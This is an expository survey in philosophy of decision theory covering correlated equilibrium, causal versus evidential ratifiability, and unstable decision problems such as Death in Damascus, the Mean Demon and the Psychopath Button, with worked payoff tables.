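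Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, justifies correlated equilibrium without assuming that players know one another to be rational. He considers rules that assign to every game a set of distributions, from which a mediator could draw recommendations for the players. He proves that correlated equilibrium is the only such rule with the following properties:

- It never recommends an act that is worse than some other act whatever the other players do.
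- It treats duplicates of an act as interchangeable if they carry the same information about the other players.
- If it selects a distribution for each of two games, it also selects that distribution for a lottery between them.
- It selects at least one distribution for every game, and any mixture of distributions that it selects.
- It is continuous, in the sense that a limit of selected distributions is itself selected for the limiting game.

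Nash equilibrium lacks only the property about mixtures, because mixing two Nash equilibria can make the players' acts dependent on each other even if the acts were independent in each equilibrium.

Brandl's result strengthens the case for correlated equilibrium as a standard, but it doesn't answer Bacharach and Hurley. The mediator's distribution takes the place of the prior, and the axioms usually allow many distributions for the same game.

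Brandl also shows what happens if players don't learn from their own recommendations. In his example, only the row player has anything at stake.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 4 | 0 |
| **Second** | 2 | 2 |
| **Third** | 3 | 3 |

The mediator draws "first, left" with probability 1/2, and "second, left" and "second, right" with probability 1/4 each. A row player who always obeys gets 3 on average. She can't do better by committing to one act beforehand, since the first and third would also give her 3 and the second only 2. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a correlated equilibrium because it only rules out gains from such advance commitments. But a row player who hears "second" would get 3 instead of 2 by switching to the third act, so the second act is not ratifiable and the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

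### What a deviation would bring about

Each of Aumann's possible worlds specifies what every player does, but not what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. To evaluate a deviation, Aumann changes the deviating player's act and holds the others' acts fixed. A critic could object that this assumes the others would still have acted the same way, which the model cannot express.

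Larrouy and Lecouteux cite Oliver Board's 2006 reply, which showed that if the players' acts are causally independent, rationality in Aumann's sense is equivalent to causal rationality, which takes account of what a deviation would bring about. Aumann can therefore leave out the causal details when this condition holds. The condition plays much the same role as Shin's axiom about the nearest subjective state, and is reasonable for the same games.

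Larrouy and Lecouteux accept that choices are causally independent, but they doubt that rational players' beliefs must reflect this. They draw on the theory that people predict others by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's place. A player who does this tends to attribute her own inclinations to the other player, so her beliefs about him can vary with her own act.

Larrouy and Lecouteux apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate if and only if she does. She then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Cooperating is not causally ratifiable, because once she expects the other player to cooperate, defecting would give her 3. Larrouy and Lecouteux still consider her rational,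 since in their view Bayesian rationality requires only that she choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it, and ratifiability is an additional assumption. They prove that if some combination of acts is better than a Nash equilibrium for at least one player and worse for none, players who are rational in this sense can end up playing that combination.

In support, Larrouy and Lecouteux cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), whose subjects cooperated more often when they did not know the other player's choice than when they knew that he had cooperated. This is some evidence that people treat their own choices as signs of other people's, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Larrouy and Lecouteux recommend V where Aumann uses U, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will reject their standard of rationality. Their cooperative outcome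 is also fragile because, as they acknowledge, two players may arrive at different beliefs, and then one may cooperate alone and get nothing.

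## Decision problems with no ratifiable act, or with several

Skyrms does not report what Shin's chapter says about decision instability, where choosing any available act gives the agent reason to prefer another. Shin does not mention it in the abstract of his companion paper. Other philosophers have applied ratifiability to such cases, mostly in its causal form, and disagree about what an agent should do when no act is ratifiable or several are.

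### Death in Damascus

The best-known case comes from a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, and which Armendt (2019) quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death knocks on his door there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

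To turn the story into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose the man knows that Death goes to the city written in an appointment book, which someone filled in weeks earlier on the basis of highly reliable predictions. The man survives only if the book names the city he is not in. Neither staying in Damascus nor going to Aleppo is ratifiable, because settling on either city gives him strong evidence that the book names it, and he would then prefer the other.

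A small advantage for one city does not make choosing it ratifiable. Harper gives meeting Death a value of −100 and escaping a value of 0, and adds 5 for staying in Damascus, where the man could visit his mother. Damascus now has the higher evidential expected value, since he expects to die wherever he goes. But once he had settled on Damascus, he would expect to do far better in Aleppo.

### The Mean Demon and the chance device

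Skyrms's Mean Demon has the same structure but unequal penalties. A demon who never errs has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose, and penalizes her if she does what he predicted.

| | Demon predicted the first act | Demon predicted the second act |
|---|---|---|
| **First act** | −50 | 0 |
| **Second act** | 0 | −100 |

If she settles on the first act, she is certain that the demon predicted it, so the first act is worth −50 and the second 0. If she settles on the second act, it is worth −100 and the first 0, so both acts fail the causal test.

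Evidential ratifiability gives the same verdicts if her decision screens off her performance from the demon's prediction. But suppose the demon predicted what she would actually do, even if something stopped her from carrying out her decision. After deciding on the first act, she would expect to lose 50 by doing it and 100 by doing the second instead. The first act is then evidentially ratifiable and the second is not, so this case is unstable only on the causal notion.

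A mixed act can restore stability on the causal notion too. Let x be the chance that a device selects the first act for her. Suppose the demon can foresee that she will use the device but not which act it will select. Suppose also that, given this mixed act, she assigns the same probability x to his having predicted the first act. The first act is then worth −50x to her and the second −100(1 − x).

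| Chance of the first act | Worth of the first act | Worth of the second act |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −25 | −50 |
| 2/3 | −33⅓ | −33⅓ |
| 9/10 | −45 | −10 |

The value of a mixed act is a weighted average of the values of the acts it mixes. If one of those acts is better than the other, she would do better to choose it than to mix. The two are equally good only when 50x = 100(1 − x), where x is the probability of choosing the first act, so x = 2/3. Choosing the first act with probability 2/3 is therefore ratifiable, and her average penalty is 33⅓. In Death in Damascus, where the penalties are equal, Harper recommends choosing each city with probability 1/2. He too assumes that Death can predict which mixed act the man will choose but not the outcome of the randomizing device.

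The remedy fails without that assumption. If the demon could foresee the outcome, he would penalize her every time, and she would lose 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 100 = 66⅔ on average with the mixed act. If the probability that he predicted the first act is held fixed at 2/3, she would lose only 33⅓ on average by choosing either act outright, so the mixed act would not be ratifiable.

### What an agent can know about her own choice

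Skyrms's lemma assumes that an agent knows both that she will maximize causal expected utility and which act each possible piece of information would lead her to choose. An agent who faces the Mean Demon can't know both when mixed acts are unavailable.

Suppose she knew that some piece of information would lead her to choose the first act. On receiving it, she would be certain that the demon had predicted the first act. She would then lose nothing by choosing the second act, so she should choose that instead. The same reasoning rules out any information that she knows would lead her to choose the second act.

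Skyrms finds that the assumptions become barely consistent if the agent does not know how she would break a tie. She must then think it 2/3 likely that she will choose the first act, and no information may change this probability. At any other probability, one act would be strictly better, so she would know that she was about to choose it, and the demon would have predicted it. At 2/3, both acts maximize expected utility, so she cannot infer which act she will choose from knowing that she will maximize it. If she maximizes expected utility without knowing that she does, any probability is possible.

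Games with these payoffs still have an equilibrium. Her self-knowledge is incompatible only with an opponent who always guesses right. Suppose instead that the demon is an ordinary opponent who gains whatever she loses and has no special insight into her choice. In equilibrium she does the first act with probability 2/3, and he independently predicts it with probability 2/3. Settling on an act then gives her no new information about him, so both acts are worth −33⅓ whichever she settles on, and both are ratifiable.

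### When a ratifiable mixed act must exist

Skyrms warned against taking the existence of ratifiable acts for granted. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that at least one act, simple or mixed, is causally ratifiable if there are finitely many states, outcomes and simple acts, and two other conditions hold.

The first is that randomizing costs nothing. In each state, a mixed act must give the agent exactly the lottery over outcomes that its chances imply, with no extra penalty. The second is that randomizing is not evidence in itself. If the agent does A with probability x and B otherwise, then for every state K

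P(K | mixed act) = x · P(K | A) + (1 − x) · P(K | B)

The proof resembles Nash's proof that games have equilibria. For each act m, simple or mixed, Halpern takes the set of acts that are best given the beliefs the agent would have on choosing m. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of its members. The two conditions also ensure that the values of the acts change continuously with m. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some m then belongs to its own set of best acts, which means m is ratifiable.

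Halpern uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show why the second condition is needed. An agent must take either a red box or a blue one, and a very accurate predictor has put $1,000 in the box he expects her to leave. Neither simple act is ratifiable, but choosing each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable under the two conditions. Now suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he expects her to randomize. If she settles on any mixed act, she will think the money is in the red box and prefer to take that box outright. If she settles on the red box, she will think the money is in the blue one. No act is ratifiable, even though randomizing still carries no penalty.

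In the Mean Demon problem, the ratifiable mixed act is exactly as good as each simple act, given the beliefs that go with it. If using the device lowered her payoff at all, she would do better to pick an act outright, and the mixed act would no longer be ratifiable. Halpern doesn't consider such losses unusual, since randomizing takes mental effort. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, and any loss from randomizing destroys it.

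Armendt mentions Paul Weirich's version of Death in Damascus, in which, if the man randomizes, Death breaks off his appointments and finds him wherever he is. Armendt agrees that forbidding or penalizing mixed acts is a restrictive assumption, but cautions against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. The caution seems right, because the man in the original story has two cities to choose between, and a theory of rational choice should yield advice for him even if he has no way to randomize.

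### Several ratifiable acts

In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, the agent gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second if the demon correctly predicts her choice, and 0 otherwise. Both acts are causally ratifiable because once she settles on either one, she expects to get 0 from the other. However, she expects twice as much if she settles on the second act as she does if she settles on the first.

Under Halpern's two conditions, a third act is also ratifiable, namely choosing the first act with probability 2/3. Both simple acts are then worth 2/3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either of them to the mixture. The mixture is the worst of the three ratifiable acts. It is still ratifiable because ratifiability requires only that the agent can't do better by changing her act while the prediction stays the same, not that the prediction is a good one for her.

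Evidential ratifiability can do better here. If the demon predicted the act she actually performs, then even after deciding on the first act she would expect 1 from performing it and 2 from performing the second, so only the second would be evidentially ratifiable. A causal theorist would object that the demon has already arranged the reward, so an agent who is nearly sure the reward is for the first act should perform that act.

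### The Psychopath Button

The philosopher Andy Egan revived interest in unstable decisions in 2007, long after Shin's chapter. In Egan's Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live among them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

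Suppose, for illustration, that pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that refraining is worth 0. Suppose also that he would think himself 95% likely to be a psychopath if he decided to press, and 5% likely if he decided to refrain.

| What Paul has settled on | Worth of pressing | Worth of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5 | 0 |
| Refrain | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0 |

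Neither act is ratifiable, but the case is asymmetrical, unlike Death in Damascus. Egan and many others find it obvious that Paul should refrain. But pressing has the higher causal expected utility, calculated from Paul's initial confidence that he is not a psychopath. Egan concluded that causal decision theory is mistaken, because it endorses an act that the agent confidently expects to turn out worse.

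Ratifiability explains what is wrong with pressing, but it also counts against refraining. On Halpern's conditions, the only ratifiable act is to press with probability 1/22. This is odd advice. The condition that randomizing is not evidence is also doubtful here, because being willing to leave a mass killing to a lottery might be a sign of psychopathy.

Armendt defends causal decision theory against a companion case of Egan's, in which a woman is deciding whether to shoot her rival. She is a good shot, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Armendt replies that Egan takes advice that was right at one moment and applies it at a later one. Once the woman leans towards shooting, she has reason to think she has the lesion, and under the theory she should then not shoot. This answers the charge that, under the theory, she should do what she expects to turn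 out worse. But as she comes to expect that she won't shoot, shooting looks better again, so she still needs to know where to stop deliberating.

### Whether a rational choice must be ratifiable

Harper holds that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts and, if there are several, the one with the highest causal expected utility given her current beliefs. He rules out unratifiable acts because committing to one gives the agent evidence that her commitment is irrational. He regards cases with no ratifiable act as "genuinely pathological" and is content for the theory to make no recommendation in them.

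Skyrms devised a three-shell game that shows how following this rule can leave an agent worse off. A very good predictor has placed money according to which shell he expects the agent to choose.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell 1** | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| **Shell 2** | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| **Shell 3** | $0 | $100 | $20 |

The only ratifiable simple act is to choose the first shell and get ten cents. If the agent settles on the second shell, she expects $10 but would rather have the $100 under the third. If she settles on the third, she expects $20 but would rather have the $200 under the second. Either choice would still leave her far richer than the ratifiable one. Harper answers that she should choose the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3. This mixed act is ratifiable and worth about $73, provided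 that randomizing meets Halpern's conditions. Harper concedes that the probabilities given a mixed act may not combine in this way. If they don't, or if the agent has no chance device, she may get only ten cents by following his rule. Halpern also rejects the label "pathological" for problems in which randomizing has a cost.

Rabinowicz draws the opposite conclusion and gives stability no weight. In 1985 he argued from an example in which insisting on a ratifiable act seems foolish, and which Harper describes as similar to the shell game. By 1988, according to Skyrms, he advised an agent with no ratifiable act to choose the act with the highest current expected utility. Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees such a problem coming "may as well" do this, even though she expects to regret it.

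Current expected utility depends on what the agent already expects to do. If she thinks it 50% likely that the Mean Demon predicted the first act, the rule recommends the first, and she will lose 50. If she thinks it 90% likely, the rule recommends the second, and she will lose 100. In both cases she could have worked out beforehand that her choice would overturn the beliefs it was based on. Paul would press the button for the same kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Egan's cases count against rules that ignore the information an act provides, but not against causal decision theory itself.

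The philosopher James Joyce takes a middle position in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). He thinks an agent should revise her beliefs about the state of the world as she comes to expect one act, and then evaluate her options again, but the act she ends up choosing need not be ratifiable. In the Mean Demon problem, an agent who thinks it 90% likely that she will do the first act finds the second better and leans towards it. Once her probability for the first act falls below 2/3, she finds the first better and leans back. Her deliberation can settle only at 2/3, where both acts are worth −33⅓ and she may pick either. After picking one, she will have evidence that the other would have been better, but Joyce denies that this regret makes her choice irrational.

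This proposal doesn't require a chance device, because the 2/3 describes the agent's uncertainty about what she will do, not an option she chooses. Halpern agrees with Joyce that an act can be right even if the agent regrets it. Armendt gives a good reason for using the information, which is that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when she makes it. But the agent acquires another relevant belief as soon as she picks an act, and it is hard to see why that belief shouldn't count if those formed just before it do. Frank Arntzenius also thinks that deliberation can end in such a balance, but he holds that the regret counts against the act.

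Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on an option. Their objection is strongest in the Psychopath Button. With the numbers above, Paul's deliberation stops when he assigns probability 1/22 to pressing. Both acts are then worth 0, so he may press, which is what Egan found irrational. In the Nice Demon problem, the result depends on how likely the agent initially thinks she is to do each act. If she starts with a probability above 2/3 for the first act, each revision makes that act look better, and she ends up with 1 when she could have had 2.

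J. Dmitri Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) propose measuring how far an act passes or fails the ratifiability test. For two options, an act's degree of ratifiability is its worth minus the worth of the other act, both judged by the beliefs that go with choosing the first act. The agent should prefer the act with the higher degree.

| Problem | Act | Its worth once chosen | Worth of the other act | Degree |
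|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Demon | First | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Mean Demon | Second | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Nice Demon | First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nice Demon | Second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Psychopath Button | Press | −94.5 | 0 | −94.5 |
| Psychopath Button | Refrain | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The measure gives the intuitive answer in all three problems without using mixed acts or depending on what the agent initially expects to do. It also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the degrees are 1,000 for taking both and −1,000 for taking one. Jack Spencer (2023) argues that it sometimes forbids an act the agent is going to perform, even though that act has better prospects than any other given the information that performing it provides. Rhys Borchert and Spencer (2024) argue more generally that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.
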